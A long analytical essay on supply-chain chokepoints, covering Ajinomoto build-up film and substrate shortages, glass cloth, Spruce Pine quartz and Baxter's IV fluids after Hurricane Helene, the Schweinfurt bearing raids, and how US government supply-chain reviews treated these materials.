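A processor's contacts are far smaller and closer together than those on a computer's main circuit board, so the substrate under the chip spreads the connections out through several levels of copper wiring. Substrate makers once insulated these levels with ink, which was slow to apply and dry and attracted impurities. According to *Sprinting a marathon*, Ajinomoto's own history of the product, a processor maker asked the company in 1996 for an insulating film to use instead. Ajinomoto was known for the seasoning MSG, but since the 1970s it had been looking for ways to use the by-products of MSG production in electronics.

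To build a substrate, a manufacturer presses a sheet of film onto a stiff core, makes tiny holes in it, plates it with copper and forms the wiring, then repeats the process with the next sheet. The trade uses ABF (Ajinomoto build-up film) for both the film and the finished substrates, so reports of an "ABF shortage" can refer to either.

Film production is much more concentrated than substrate production. Ajinomoto has more than 95% of the film market, according to Quartr's *Ajinomoto (2802) Investor update summary* (2026), a summary of a company briefing. GII's *ABF (Ajinomoto Build-up Film)*, a commercial market estimate, values all film sales at only $514 million in 2024 and puts about 99% of production in Japan. Sekisui Chemical, Taiyo Ink and a few others make rival films, so Ajinomoto is not strictly a sole source. But it develops its film for each customer, and a customer that switched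 would have to qualify the replacement. Substrates come from a larger group of companies, including Unimicron and Nan Ya in Taiwan and Ibiden in Japan. Another market estimate, GII's *ABF(味之素增材膜)*, gives the top seven makers about 92% of revenue.

### Which one ran short in 2020–2022?

Anyone ranking the two stages by concentration would have worried about the film. The substrates ran short instead.

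The head of Ajinomoto's chemicals business told Nikkei Asia, in *Century-old food giant Ajinomoto surprise COVID tech boom winner*, that its film factory in Gunma, north of Tokyo, was working a single shift in 2021 and could double its output by adding a second. Customers had already reserved all of Unimicron's planned substrate capacity through 2025. Ajinomoto had an interest in sounding reliable, but its customers' spending on substrates supports its account. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, blamed under-investment in substrates, and AMD paid for dedicated capacity. Intel backed a joint-venture substrate plant with Unimicron. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese trade publication, expected the plant to start commercial production in late 2022.

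The shortage caused delays and higher prices. Wu and Mochizuki (2021), in *Shares of this obscure chip component supplier have surged by over 1200%*, report that a lack of substrates lengthened the wait for Broadcom's main router chips from 63 weeks to 70. Intel warned that shortages of substrates and other parts would reduce its PC chip revenue. A substrate cost as little as about 50 cents, and only a little over $20 even for an expensive server processor.

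### Why the factories could not keep up

Substrate makers had learned to distrust booms. Their sales surged with the internet in the early 2000s, then fell late in that decade when smartphones, which did not use these substrates, began to displace PCs. Demand recovered only around 2018, with 5G networks. In between, customers pressed hard for lower prices. *The substrate crisis deepens*, from the chip industry's trade association, SEMI, describes suppliers with thin margins and weakened finances that feared being left with empty factories. Their caution was reasonable, because a chip company benefits from its supplier's spare capacity, but the supplier bears the whole loss when demand falls unless the chip company pays for that capacity.

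Fires at Unimicron's substrate plants in October 2020 and February 2021 then removed some capacity, and AMD and others moved orders to Nan Ya and Kinsus, another Taiwanese maker. However, the fires cannot have started the shortage. 3D InCites' *IFTLE 479 ABF substrate shortages consolidation continues* (2021) cites trade reports of substrate shortages in the summers of 2019 and 2020.

The same column reports that at the three main Taiwanese makers, 70% or fewer of the most advanced substrates were usable. At 70%, a factory has to start 143 substrates to deliver 100. Raising the figure to 85% would have increased deliveries by about a fifth without a new building, but larger substrates with more layers are more likely to have a defect.

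New factories were slow to open because key equipment took up to a year to deliver. Citigroup analysts forecast in July 2021 that substrate supply would grow by 16% a year through 2024 and demand by 18–19%. Even that small gap would leave 6% of orders unfilled after three years if supply and demand started out equal, because supply would grow from 100 to 156 and demand from 100 to about 166. PC sales slumped from late 2022, which eased the shortage and gave substrate makers another reason to be wary of booms.

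### More film for the same number of chips

Counting chips is a poor way to forecast demand for packaging materials, because the amount of film in a package depends on its area and its number of layers:

film needed = number of packages × panel area per package × film layers ÷ share that pass inspection

Manufacturers build many substrates at once on a large panel and then cut them apart. A panel 515 mm square yields 270 substrates of 830 mm², but only 20 of 10,000 mm², the size of a large AI package, according to the Korean business daily Edaily (Song, 2026). The bigger substrate has 12 times the area but uses 13.5 times as much of the panel, because large squares leave more waste around the edges.

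Wccftech's *The Seasoning Company Behind Your Food Flavors Controls The Future Of AI*, a less reliable source, gives a range of 8 to 16 or more film layers per AI accelerator. The table shows the film needed for one million chips at 8 layers and at 16. The last row applies the 70% pass rate from 2021.

| Substrate for each chip | Film for one million chips | Compared with the first row |
| --- | --- | --- |
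| 830 mm², 8 layers, all pass | 7,900 m² | 1 |
| 10,000 mm², 8 layers, all pass | 106,000 m² | 13.5 times |
| 10,000 mm², 16 layers, all pass | 212,000 m² | 27 times |
| 10,000 mm², 16 layers, 70% pass | 303,000 m² | 39 times |

Wccftech itself estimates that an accelerator needs 15 to 18 times as much film as a more ordinary package, a range between the figures in the second and third rows.

A small change in the mix of chips is therefore enough to cause trouble. If one chip in twenty moves from the package in the first row to the one in the third, total film use becomes 0.95 + 0.05 × 27, or 2.3 times what it was, with no increase in the number of chips sold. Substrate makers also have more work, since they have to laminate, plate and pattern every additional layer.

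### What a map leaves out

A supplier map drawn in 2018 could have included every company in this account and still given no warning of the bottleneck. This kind of bottleneck depends on how close each factory is to capacity, how fast its orders are growing and how long an expansion would take, and supplier maps rarely show any of these.

If demand grows by a fraction g each year and new capacity takes n years to build and qualify, the owner has to start expanding by the time the factory is running at 1/(1+g)ⁿ of its capacity. Otherwise orders will exceed capacity before the expansion is ready.

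| Yearly growth in demand | Latest starting point if expansion takes 2 years | Latest starting point if it takes 4 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 91% full | 82% full |
| 18.5% | 71% full | 51% full |
| 50% | 44% full | 20% full |

At the growth rate Citigroup forecast in 2021, a company with more than a quarter of its factory capacity idle may already be late in starting to expand, even though an official reading a survey would think that much spare capacity was comfortable. Few companies would build more with so much idle unless a customer promised to buy the output, particularly after a slump.

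Japanese officials had these materials on a list. A fiscal 2022 study for METI, the economy ministry, surveyed market trends for eight materials used in package substrates, including insulating film and glass cloth. An annual market survey that showed order books and how much of their capacity factories were using would be much more useful for spotting a bottleneck caused by surging demand than a more detailed supply-chain map made once.

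### Subsidies for chip factories

Governments instead saw that carmakers and electronics companies were short of chips, so the obvious remedy was to help build chip factories. But a chip from a new American factory still needs a substrate, and if the substrate comes from Taiwan and its film from Japan, the factory has removed only one of the dependencies. In March 2021, the 3D InCites column was already calling for advanced packaging to return to the United States.

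The American CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 allowed funding for packaging, but most of its $39 billion in manufacturing subsidies went to chip factories. The Commerce Department's main awards for substrates came more than two years after the law passed. It offered up to $75 million towards a factory for glass-core substrates in Georgia, owned by the Korean-backed firm Absolics, and up to $300 million for research, divided equally among Absolics, the equipment maker Applied Materials and Arizona State University. These awards total at most $375 million, less than 1% of the roughly $50 billion the Act provided for chip manufacturing and research. Larger grants went to packaging plants, but these buy substrates and so do not add to the supply.

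Most of the substrate money also went to designs not yet in wide use. Applied Materials, for instance, was developing substrates with a silicon core, which it described in a talk at a 2025 IEEE event for packaging engineers. Such designs may eventually reduce the need for today's core materials, but in the meantime they could do little about a shortage of conventional substrates.

### The shortage returns

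Demand for AI processors has since made substrates scarce again. Wang (2026), in *AI demand pushes global ABF substrate market into shortage*, expects the shortage to last through 2028, while Wccftech's *MSG Maker, Ajinomoto, To Raise Prices By 30%* puts its end at late 2027. The Wccftech article also reports contract price rises of 5–10% for the second half of 2026 and rises of over 30% for substrates bought at short notice.

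The largest buyers have responded much as AMD did in 2021. *AI chip demand revives co-investment deals as ABF substrate capacity fills* (Wang, 2026) reports that Nvidia, AMD and the big cloud companies have reserved substrate capacity through 2028 and are pressing suppliers to plan for 2029 and 2030. Joint investment addresses the old problem of who pays for an empty factory, but it also lets the companies with the most money secure substrates first. In 2021 the firms that supply chips to carmakers struggled to get substrates because they lacked Intel's bargaining power, and smaller designers of AI chips could now face a similar problem.

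It is harder to establish whether the film is also in short supply. Ajinomoto opened a new plant in Gunma for varnish, the liquid from which it makes the film, and had it in full operation by October 2025. In February 2026, the company's head of investor relations said it could meet the strong demand for high-end film (*Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*). In June, its chief executive said it could meet demand through 2030 and would put expansion ahead of price rises, according to a second-hand account in Digital Today's *Ajinomoto plans major capacity expansion as demand surges for ABF material*. Ajinomoto's *Q1 FY2027 Earnings Call Transcript*, from August 2026, reports that sales in the division that includes the film were 50% higher than a year earlier and profit was 70% higher.

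Song's industry sources disagree. They said in August that production lines were already full and that Ajinomoto had decided to prioritize AI and other high-performance uses for limited supplies. Both accounts could be partly right, because Ajinomoto makes the varnish itself but contracts out the other steps. It could have plenty of varnish while its contractors' lines are full. But according to Quartr's summary, production could increase by moving from one shift to several, which is hard to reconcile with full lines unless the shortage is of workers or of one particular grade.

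The company's promise for 2030 can be tested roughly. TrendForce's *Japanese Firm Ajinomoto to Invest JPY 25 Billion by 2030* (2025) reports a plan to raise film capacity by 50%. If that means 50% more equipment, and a second shift could still double the output of all of it, production could triple between 2025 and 2030. That would cover demand growth of about 25% a year, if supply matched demand at the start. Ajinomoto's briefing cites forecasts that the market for logic chips, which include processors, will grow by 37% in 2026 and 27% in 2027. These forecasts are for sales, not film area, so the comparison is loose, but the promise seems to depend on AI demand slowing before the end of the decade.

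A third film plant will come too late to help. TrendForce's *Ajinomoto Boosts Chip Materials Business With ¥1.2B Land Buy for 2032 Plant* (2026) reports that Ajinomoto plans to start building the plant in Gifu prefecture in 2028 and open it in 2032, though the company has suggested that it could bring the date forward.

Reports of a price rise are less certain. In May, DIGITIMES's *Ajinomoto raises ABF substrate film prices 30%* reported that Ajinomoto had told substrate makers to expect the increase from the third quarter. Wccftech treated the report as a market rumour. An activist investor, Palliser Capital, had urged the company in March to raise film prices by more than 30%, according to TechNews' *激進投資機構看好味之素壟斷地位，喊 ABF 應調漲逾 30%* (2026), so the rumour may have started there. Ajinomoto's August results don't show whether prices rose, because they cover April to June, before the supposed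 increase. The company attributed its higher profit in those months to strong demand and a more profitable mix of products.

*Ajinomoto reportedly cuts ABF chip packaging film supply to China by 30%* (James, 2026) describes another unconfirmed report, which followed Chinese limits on rare-earth exports. China makes less than 5% of the film it needs, so such a cut would hurt. But it would not prove that Ajinomoto had run out of capacity, since a company can withhold a product for political reasons or to serve customers who pay more.

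### Glass cloth

The evidence of a shortage is much stronger for another material in the same package, the low-expansion glass cloth used in the substrate's core. The core contains resin reinforced with woven glass fibre. When a processor heats up, the silicon expands very little, but an ordinary core expands more and pulls against it, which can bend the package and crack its connections. If a core expands by ten millionths of its length more than silicon for each degree, an 80-degree rise creates a mismatch of about 0.02 mm across a 29 mm package and 0.08 mm across a 100 mm one. Large AI packages therefore need low-expansion cloth, and the Japanese company Nittobo is its leading maker.

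*ABF substrate shortages project further constraints into 2021* (2020), from the electronic parts dealer Fusion Worldwide, had already blamed a July 2020 fire at Nittobo for worsening the "ABF" shortage. Nittobo makes glass cloth, which is two stages away from the product the shortage was named after.

Rivals cannot easily copy the cloth. DIGITIMES's *AI驅動高階玻纖布需求 帶動台日業者擴產與第二梯隊供應商布局* (2026) lists the obstacles as the glass recipe, melting the glass and drawing it into fibres, weaving the fibres into extremely thin cloth, and passing customers' tests. Taiwan Glass, Nan Ya and Fulltech are trying to become second sources. Their new capacity will add usable supply only once yields are high enough and substrate makers have qualified the cloth.

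In June, *High-end fiberglass cloth supply tightens; shortages to persist through 2027* (Wang, 2026) reported that even Nittobo and Taiwan Glass, the two largest suppliers of high-end cloth, could not fill their orders. Nittobo has since committed another ¥20 billion, about $127 million. *Nittobo's T-Glass supply crunch deepens despite 3.6-fold capacity expansion plan* (Li, 2026) reports that the investment will raise capacity for the low-expansion cloth to 3.6 times its fiscal 2025 level by fiscal 2029, or about 38% growth a year. Nittobo probably would not add capacity this fast if it expected the boom to pass quickly.

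Every large package needs all of these materials, so the scarcest one limits how many can be made. If there is enough film for 150 packages, enough substrate capacity for 120 and enough cloth for 90, the industry can make only 90. It will still make only 90 if a government or chip company pays to expand substrate capacity by 40 packages or to build a new film plant.

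## What decides whether a stoppage becomes a shortage: Spruce Pine and Hurricane Helene

On 26 September 2024, the two companies that mine high-purity quartz at Spruce Pine, North Carolina, shut down as Hurricane Helene approached. One was shipping again two weeks later, and no chip factory seems to have stopped for lack of quartz. The same storm flooded a factory in the next county where Baxter, a medical supplier, made about 60% of the intravenous (IV) fluids used in the United States, and hospitals across the country postponed surgeries. Spruce Pine had the larger share of its market, so market share cannot explain why only the Baxter stoppage disrupted users.

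### Why crucibles need this quartz

Silicon melts at just over 1,400°C, and the melt slowly dissolves the inner wall of the crucible. Impurities in that wall can get into the silicon crystal, so crucible makers use the purest quartz for the inner layer. Spruce Pine quartz is more than 99.999% pure, with fewer than ten parts of impurity per million, according to Goodin (2026) in *Quartz (High-Purity and Industrial Cultured Crystal)*, a yearly data sheet from the US Geological Survey (USGS). In April 2025 China announced more than 35 million tons of reserves that had reached 99.995% to 99.998% purity in early tests. That is 20 to 50 parts of impurity per million, at least two to five times as much as in Spruce Pine quartz.

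TechInsights' *Hurricane Helene Disrupts Access to the World's most Critical Quartz Mine* mentions other deposits in Africa, Brazil and Russia, but none that matches Spruce Pine in purity and capacity. It calls the area a single-source supplier, but "chokepoint" is more accurate because two companies, Sibelco and The Quartz Corp, operate there.

Estimates of Spruce Pine's share run from 70% to 90%, but they do not all measure the same thing. Bloomberg's *Chip Firms Watching Quartz Supply After Hurricane Shut Mines* (2024) cites its research arm's estimate that the two operations supply more than 80% of commercial high-purity quartz. Everstream, which sells supply-chain warnings, gives 70–90% of the same market in *Hurricane disrupts key quartz mines in the U.S*. ABC News' *North Carolina maker of high-purity quartz back operating post-Helene* attributes the same range to Vince Beiser, who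 wrote a book about sand, but as the share of the world's crucibles made from Spruce Pine quartz. That share could be higher than the share of quartz by weight, because a crucible needs the best material only on the inside. Nobody can check these figures against an official count, because USGS has no data on world production.

### What officials had on record

USGS knew about the material before the storm. Its quartz sheet was titled "Quartz Crystal (Industrial)" in *Mineral Commodity Summaries 2023* (2023), and the title included the words "High-Purity" in *Mineral Commodity Summaries 2024* (2024). On the scale of knowledge used for the other cases, the dependency was therefore known to officials on 25 September 2024, at least to the government's mineral specialists. Beiser's book had described it to general readers in 2018.

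In the first sheet published after the storm, *Quartz (High-Purity and Industrial Cultured Crystal)*, Goodin (2025) named Spruce Pine and warned that most uses have no economic substitute. The sheet's numbers would have been little help in an emergency. American companies sold or used an estimated 200,000 tons of high-purity quartz in 2024, but USGS rounds that figure to the nearest 100,000 tons to protect company data. The figure covers any ground natural quartz with less than 100 parts of impurity per million. Bloomberg puts Spruce Pine's output of extremely pure quartz at about 20,000 tons a year, so losing all of it might not change the rounded national total. The sheet also has no import or export figures, because the customs codes combine this quartz with other sand and quartz, much as the code for neon combines several gases.

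The official US list of critical minerals did not include high-purity quartz. In *Methodology and Technical Input for the 2025 U.S. List of Critical Minerals*, Nassar, Pineault and colleagues (2025) assessed 84 mineral commodities, including feldspar and mica but not high-purity quartz. The Spruce Pine companies mine all three from the same rock. The researchers rated the economic risk from feldspar as negligible and from mica as limited.

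Nassar and colleagues might well have missed high-purity quartz even if they had assessed it. Their main test simulates a foreign country cutting off exports to the United States for a year, and the United States is the leading producer of this quartz. Their second test looks for minerals with only one American producer, which they call a single point of failure, but Spruce Pine has two producers. Both use the same mountain roads and local power supply, so a storm can stop them together, and counting companies does not reveal this common-mode failure. Nassar and colleagues left natural hazards out of the calculation, though they suggest that decision-makers may want to consider them.

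The final list came out in November 2025, more than a year after Helene. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Geological Survey's Critical Minerals List* gives all 60 entries, and quartz is not one of them. Silicon is on the list, but USGS recommended it because of the risk to ferroalloys, which steelmakers use. Omitting quartz is defensible if the list is meant to measure foreign threats, but an official who used it as an inventory of materials essential to American industry would miss Spruce Pine.

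### Two weeks without new quartz

Helene and an earlier storm dropped 20 to 25 inches of rain on Spruce Pine. On 1 October Sibelco declared force majeure, which releases a company from delivery obligations when events are beyond its control. Everstream reported flooding and collapsed bridges on the railway, and said major roads were still closed on 8 October. Local officials expected that fully restoring electricity would take up to three weeks.

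The storm largely spared the mines themselves. Mining Weekly's *North Carolina quartz mine owner says Helene damage was minimal* reports that Sibelco found only minor damage and that its finished stock was unharmed, so restoring power mattered more than rebuilding. The Quartz Corp (2024) found damage mostly in supporting units. On 10 October Sibelco announced that it had restarted production and resumed shipments to customers. The Quartz Corp followed with a gradual restart while up to a quarter of its workforce was helping the local community, and expected to return to normal operation within weeks. According to Goodin's 2025 sheet, both companies returned to full capacity and resumed shipments in October, so full recovery took at most five weeks.

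Stocks could cover the stoppage. The Quartz Corp purifies its quartz in Norway, where it had stockpiled raw material as part of its planning after Covid-19. It also held finished quartz. GlobalWafers, a large wafer maker in Taiwan, told Bloomberg that its crucible suppliers had enough inventory. TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix and Infineon expected no significant effect on chip production.

Companies have a motive to reassure their customers, and none of these statements gives a number of weeks. Outside estimates were less reassuring, but they also suggested that a short stoppage would do little harm. S&P Global's *Hurricane Helene* forecast minimal disruption if the mines restarted within two weeks. Everstream expected stocks to prevent a significant chip shortage for one or two months, with strain starting after three. Semiconductor Digest wrote that the extra inventory companies had kept since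 the pandemic might last only a few months.

Prices also suggest that quartz did not run short. The top of the USGS price range fell from $20,000 a ton in 2023 to $17,000 in 2024 and $12,000 in 2025. But an annual range could hide a brief jump in October, and demand from solar manufacturers, who use the same crucibles, fell in 2024 and 2025, which may have lowered prices. That slump was another piece of luck, because stocks would probably have been smaller if the storm had arrived during a boom like the one that filled the substrate makers' order books.

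People who raised the alarm over Spruce Pine were right about the dependency, but a shortage was not imminent. The government had done nothing visible to reduce the exposure, but companies had lengthened their time to survive. The dependency was therefore already *known and acted on* for an outage of a few weeks.

### If the mines had stayed shut

The stocks in a supply chain add up. Suppose crucible makers hold six weeks of quartz, the companies that grow silicon crystals hold five weeks of crucibles, and chipmakers hold eight weeks of wafers. These figures are invented, and the table assumes that no other quartz is available and nobody cuts consumption.

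| Quartz deliveries stop for | Crucible makers idle | Crystal growers idle | Chipmakers idle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 weeks | none | none | none |
| 12 weeks | 6 weeks | 1 week | none |
| 26 weeks | 20 weeks | 15 weeks | 7 weeks |
| 52 weeks | 46 weeks | 41 weeks | 33 weeks |

Chipmakers would therefore be the last to notice. If an official asked only them, they would report no problem for more than four months, and by then crucible makers would have been idle for three months.

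Higher prices would bring in some substitutes. Goodin's 2025 sheet identifies cultured quartz, which manufacturers grow artificially, as a possible substitute that few users choose because of its cost. It sold for about $200 a kilogram in 2024, against at most $17 for ground high-purity quartz. Replacing all 20,000 tons at that price would cost $4 billion a year, less than 1% of the world's chip sales, so the chip industry could afford it to keep running. Volume is the harder problem, since TechInsights found that synthetic quartz was not yet available on the necessary scale. Crucible makers would presumably also have to qualify a new material before using it.

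Solar manufacturers would probably suffer first, because chipmakers earn much more from each kilogram of silicon and could outbid them for the remaining quartz. Chinese solar companies buy regularly from Spruce Pine, and in February 2024 one in Inner Mongolia agreed to buy $350 million of quartz from Sibelco. Bloomberg quotes a solar analyst who thought a long stoppage could speed up the move to synthetic quartz, but that would take time, and factories might stand idle in the meantime.

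A flood that destroyed the processing plants could have caused such a stoppage. The short outage in 2024 is good evidence about stocks but weak evidence about how long the plants would take to rebuild.

### The flooded Baxter factory

Baxter's factory at North Cove made about 1.5 million bags of IV fluid a day. Helene's rain broke a levee, flooded the plant and damaged the bridges leading to it. Baxter began rationing within days, limiting hospitals that bought directly from it to 40% of their usual amount of the most popular fluids. It raised the limit to 60% on 9 October. Baxter restarted its first production line at the end of October, but the new bags had to pass quality checks and could not reach hospitals until late November.

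A hospital cannot easily store months of fluid, because the bags are heavy and bulky and eventually expire. The other manufacturers had little spare capacity. Factories abroad, including Baxter's own, could make suitable bags, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had to permit each import. The FDA acted quickly, but shipping the bags across an ocean still took time.

The time that stocks last depends on how fast users draw them down:

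time to survive = stock ÷ (weekly use − weekly supply that continues)

The table applies this to both products, with pre-storm weekly use set at 100. The stocks and the cut in hospital use are invented, but the shares and delivery times are roughly those of 2024.

| | Quartz | IV fluids |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weekly supply that continues | 20 | 40 |
| Weekly use after savings | 100 | 80 |
| Stock | 800 | 200 |
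| Time to survive | 10 weeks | 5 weeks |
| Time until new deliveries | 2 weeks | 8 weeks |
| Shortage | none | 3 weeks |

The table leaves out imports, which narrowed the gap for hospitals. But the calculation also understates how badly hospitals were affected. A chipmaker loses nothing while it draws on its stock, whereas hospitals cut their use by a fifth only by postponing operations or giving some patients fluids by mouth. The stoppage therefore affected patients weeks before the shelves would have been empty.

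Officials had seen all this before. Hospitals were short of saline, the most common IV fluid, in 2014. In September 2017 Hurricane Maria stopped Baxter's factories in Puerto Rico, which supplied many of the small bags that nurses use to dilute drugs. Hospitals went short for months, and the FDA allowed imports then too. After 2017 the government knew that a storm hitting one company could cause a national shortage, that imports would be available as a remedy, and roughly how slow they would be.

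Congress responded in part with the CARES Act of 2020, the main American law on Covid-19 relief, which required makers of certain essential drugs to prepare plans for supply risks. Such plans do not themselves create a stockpile of IV bags. IV fluid is also very cheap, so a manufacturer earns little from keeping a second factory ready. Officials knew about North Cove, but it was still insufficiently protected when Helene arrived.

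### Disasters and decisions

Gambacorta (2026), in *Chokepoints in global supply chains*, a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, argues that the efficiency of global supply chains can become a vulnerability when supply is concentrated and substitutes are few. The consequences depend on the kind of chokepoint. The bulletin draws its lessons from rare earths and hard disks, where supply stopped for very different reasons.

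In October 2011, floods in Thailand swamped factories that made hard disks and the small motors inside them. Thailand produced around 40% of the world's hard disks. Worldwide disk shipments fell by more than a quarter in the last three months of the year, and prices jumped. SupplyChainBrain, a trade news site, ran a headline saying PC shipments would fall by more than 20% in early 2012. Instead, the market research firms IDC and Gartner each found that PC shipments in the first quarter of 2012 were about 2% higher than a year earlier. PC makers got through the disk shortage by using stocks and the disks that manufacturers could still deliver. Another SupplyChainBrain headline reported a rush of orders for solid-state drives, which can replace hard disks at a higher price.

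A flooded company wants to restart as soon as possible, and its customers often help, as the carmakers did at Renesas. A government that withholds a material may want the stoppage to last. *China's New Rare Earth and Magnet Restrictions Threaten U.S. Defense Supply Chains* (Baskaran, 2025) describes Chinese controls of October 2025 that covered products with even a trace of Chinese rare earths. Baskaran saw them as leverage before a meeting between the American and Chinese presidents. China suspended the controls for a year in November, after the presidents met. Supply could return as soon as the governments agreed, because no mine or factory needed repair, but engineers could not have estimated when that would happen.

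A six-month stock is enough after a flood if repairs take five months, but whoever imposes an embargo can wait for the stock to run out. In an embargo, the stock therefore has to last until users have built or qualified another source. A stock also improves the buyer's position in negotiations, because a threat to stop supply is weaker against a buyer who can manage without it for a year.

Buyers can evade an embargo through smuggling or re-export, but neither helps when a flood has shut down their supplier. Nassar and colleagues note reports that buyers were already getting around China's restrictions on antimony, a metal used in flame retardants and ammunition.

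The critical minerals assessment models only foreign restrictions, not storms or fires. It assigns a probability of 100% to 17 Chinese restrictions because China had already announced them. The assessment is therefore a reasonable tool for rare earths, but a poor one for Spruce Pine, where the stoppage came from a hurricane.

### Ball bearings at Schweinfurt

During the Second World War, American planners searched the German economy for a part whose loss would stop everything else. They chose ball bearings, which aircraft, tanks and most other machines needed. Factories around one town, Schweinfurt, made about half of Germany's output.

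American bombers attacked Schweinfurt on 17 August 1943 and again on 14 October. The first raid cut the town's production in September to about 35% of its earlier level. The second also did heavy damage, but the Americans lost about 60 aircraft. These losses forced them to suspend deep raids without fighter escorts, and they did not return to Schweinfurt for four months.

Germany used that time to put one official in charge of bearings, with priority for workers and materials, and manufacturers moved production elsewhere. The bombs had damaged buildings more than the machine tools inside them. Factories drew on large stocks, and engineers redesigned equipment to use simpler bearings or fewer of them. After the war, the US Strategic Bombing Survey, an official study with access to German records and witnesses, found no evidence that the raids had measurably affected essential war production.

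Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, wrote in his memoirs that arms production would have stopped within four months if the Allies had hit all the bearing factories at once and kept hitting them. His account is self-interested and describes a campaign that never happened, but it doesn't really contradict the Survey. A long enough interruption in the supply of bearings might have stopped the machines that needed them. The planners were right that bearings were essential and that their production was concentrated, but they underestimated both the stocks and how much engineers could change when they had no choice.

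The German response would be harder to copy with some modern materials. Designers could replace ball bearings with plain ones in many machines, but a crystal grower who used a less pure crucible would spoil the silicon. Wartime governments can also order factories to share designs and workers, which a company with a proprietary process would normally refuse to do.

### A test for the next alarm

Concentration is a good reason to investigate a supplier, but it enters the calculation in only one place, as the supply that continues after the stoppage. An official who hears that one town makes 80% of something still needs to find out:

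- how much stock exists at every stage, including stock held abroad and finished products further down the chain;
- how much use can wait, and who is harmed by the waiting;
- which other suppliers could deliver through the same storm, war or embargo, counting only those whose product users have already qualified;
- when replacement deliveries would arrive, which may be weeks after a factory restarts;
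- whether the supplier wants to resume.

The first three answers give the time to survive, and the last two give the time to recover. In the earlier cases, the test helps explain why the resin makers' quick recovery in 2011 mattered more than their market share, and why neon users could draw on stocks in 2022 while other producers expanded.

It is useful to estimate how long a stoppage can last before it causes serious harm, because losing the same supplier can be harmless for a month and disastrous for a year. Everstream's estimate implies that a stoppage at Spruce Pine becomes dangerous somewhere beyond three months. The stoppage at North Cove was dangerous almost immediately. A government that could afford to protect only one of them against a two-month stoppage should have chosen North Cove's fluids, even though Spruce Pine's quartz had the larger market share and fewer substitutes.

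The choice is less clear for a stoppage of a year. It would depend on how long the quartz processing plants take to rebuild and how much quartz and how many crucibles and wafers companies have in stock. In October 2024 the companies said publicly that they had enough, but did not say how much.

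## What happens to warnings inside government

In February 2021, President Biden ordered a review of American supply chains, quoting the proverb about a kingdom lost for want of a nail. Carmakers were idling plants at the time for lack of cheap chips. Departments had 100 days to study four groups of products, including semiconductors and their packaging. *Building Resilient Supply Chains, Revitalizing American Manufacturing, and Fostering Broad-Based Growth* (2021), the resulting White House report, is a good place to check what officials knew about neon, quartz, packaging resin and build-up film. It came out ten years after the resin stoppage in Japan, during the substrate shortage, eight months before the invasion of Ukraine and three years before Hurricane Helene.

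### Four materials in three reviews

The Department of Commerce, which wrote the chip chapter, described the gases used in chip-making as a single market, in which six companies had about half and some 50 others shared the rest. The passage does not mention neon. Even a market with that many sellers can get half of one gas from two companies in Ukraine.

The chapter lists quartz crucibles with graphite parts and slicing wire. An equipment maker and the trade association SEMI had told the department that most such items were sole-sourced or not made in the United States. The chapter does not trace the crucibles back to their raw material, so a reader would have looked for the weak point abroad rather than in North Carolina.

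The discussion of materials omits packaging resin. Build-up film appears only as "ABF substrate", in a footnote listing materials that worried outside commenters. The chapter covers substrates in general more fully, naming eight leading makers, all Asian, and citing an industry estimate that the United States was 30 years behind in the ability to make substrates.

Commerce said that 100 days were too few to evaluate every input and warned that the materials "likely contain hidden choke points". The warning was correct, but nobody could act on it because it did not identify a supplier.

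The National Economic Council and National Security Council's *2021–2024 Quadrennial Supply Chain Review* followed in December 2024. By then Commerce had surveyed chip companies, and neon was among the six gases they most often worried about obtaining. Commerce had also built a risk-scoring tool called SCALE. According to a footnote, the tool used an import code for "other rare gases", which covers neon, and the only serious problem it flagged there was dependence on adversaries. China's share of those imports had risen from 6% in 2018 to 28% in 2023, largely replacing Russia's. The survey worked better, because a tool that flags dependence on adversaries would probably have missed dependence on Ukraine in 2021.

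The third document, the White House's *Strengthening America's Industrial Supply Chains*, is a chapter of the 2026 Economic Report of the President. It mentions none of the four materials, but this means less than the earlier omissions because the chapter is meant to explain policy rather than list inputs.

| Material | June 2021 | December 2024 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neon | Not named among chip gases | Named as a frequent worry of chip companies | Not named |
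| High-purity quartz | Crucibles only | Not named among chip materials | Not named |
| Packaging resin | Not named among chip materials | "Encapsulants" listed, but not BT resin | Not named |
| Build-up film | "ABF substrate" in a footnote | Substrates listed, but not the film | Not named |

The missing quartz in the second column is the most surprising entry, since Helene had shut Spruce Pine less than three months earlier.

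### Failure to notice or failure to act

The reviews show what reached the White House, but other officials may have known more. The next table therefore uses evidence from the earlier cases to show where each material stood on the scale of knowledge just before its trouble began.

| Material | Eve of the trouble | State of knowledge | Protection in place |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Packaging resin | 10 March 2011 | Known only to specialists | Two to four weeks of stock at two large customers |
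| Build-up film and its substrates | Spring 2019 | Known only to specialists | Spare capacity for film, little for substrates |
| Neon | 23 February 2022 | Known to officials | Chipmakers' stocks |
| High-purity quartz | 25 September 2024 | Known to officials, and acted on by companies | Stocks at several stages |

Someone knew about each of the four materials. Officials failed to notice the problem with the resin and the film. They had noticed it with neon and quartz, but the stocks that protected users belonged to companies. The American government's contribution on neon before the invasion was to tell chipmakers, thirteen days ahead, to look for other sources.

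These four cases probably make ignorance look rarer than it is. They are well documented partly because specialists were already writing about them, and a dependency nobody knew about leaves fewer records for researchers to find.

### Materials without a ministry

Steelworks produce neon as a by-product, gas companies purify it, and chipmakers use it. It is worth almost nothing to the mill, so an official responsible for steel has little reason to care about it, and an official responsible for chips sees only a gas that factories buy. South Korea had a similar problem in 2021, when a shortage of urea, best known as a fertiliser, threatened to stop its diesel lorries.

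The White House review of 2021 shows how responsibility can be lost when departments divide up the work. Commerce noted that the Pentagon was covering some chip materials in a separate chapter on critical minerals, and that the issues "are not particular to the semiconductor industry". This division sensibly avoided duplicated work, but it also gave the department that knew most about chips a reason to leave the materials to somebody else.

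The government did try to close such gaps. The 2024 review acknowledges that in 2021 the federal government had no way to combine different departments' resources. President Biden set up a task force that June and a permanent council in 2023. The Commerce Department also opened a channel for chip companies to report emerging problems, but the channel relies on companies volunteering information that they often have commercial reasons to withhold.

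A coordinating council still has to decide what to coordinate. The 2024 review measures an industry's economic importance by its contribution to GDP, employment and growth, and also assesses whether a hostile country might use the industry for coercion. Quartz from an American mountain and a $40 million market in laser gas would both score low on these measures.

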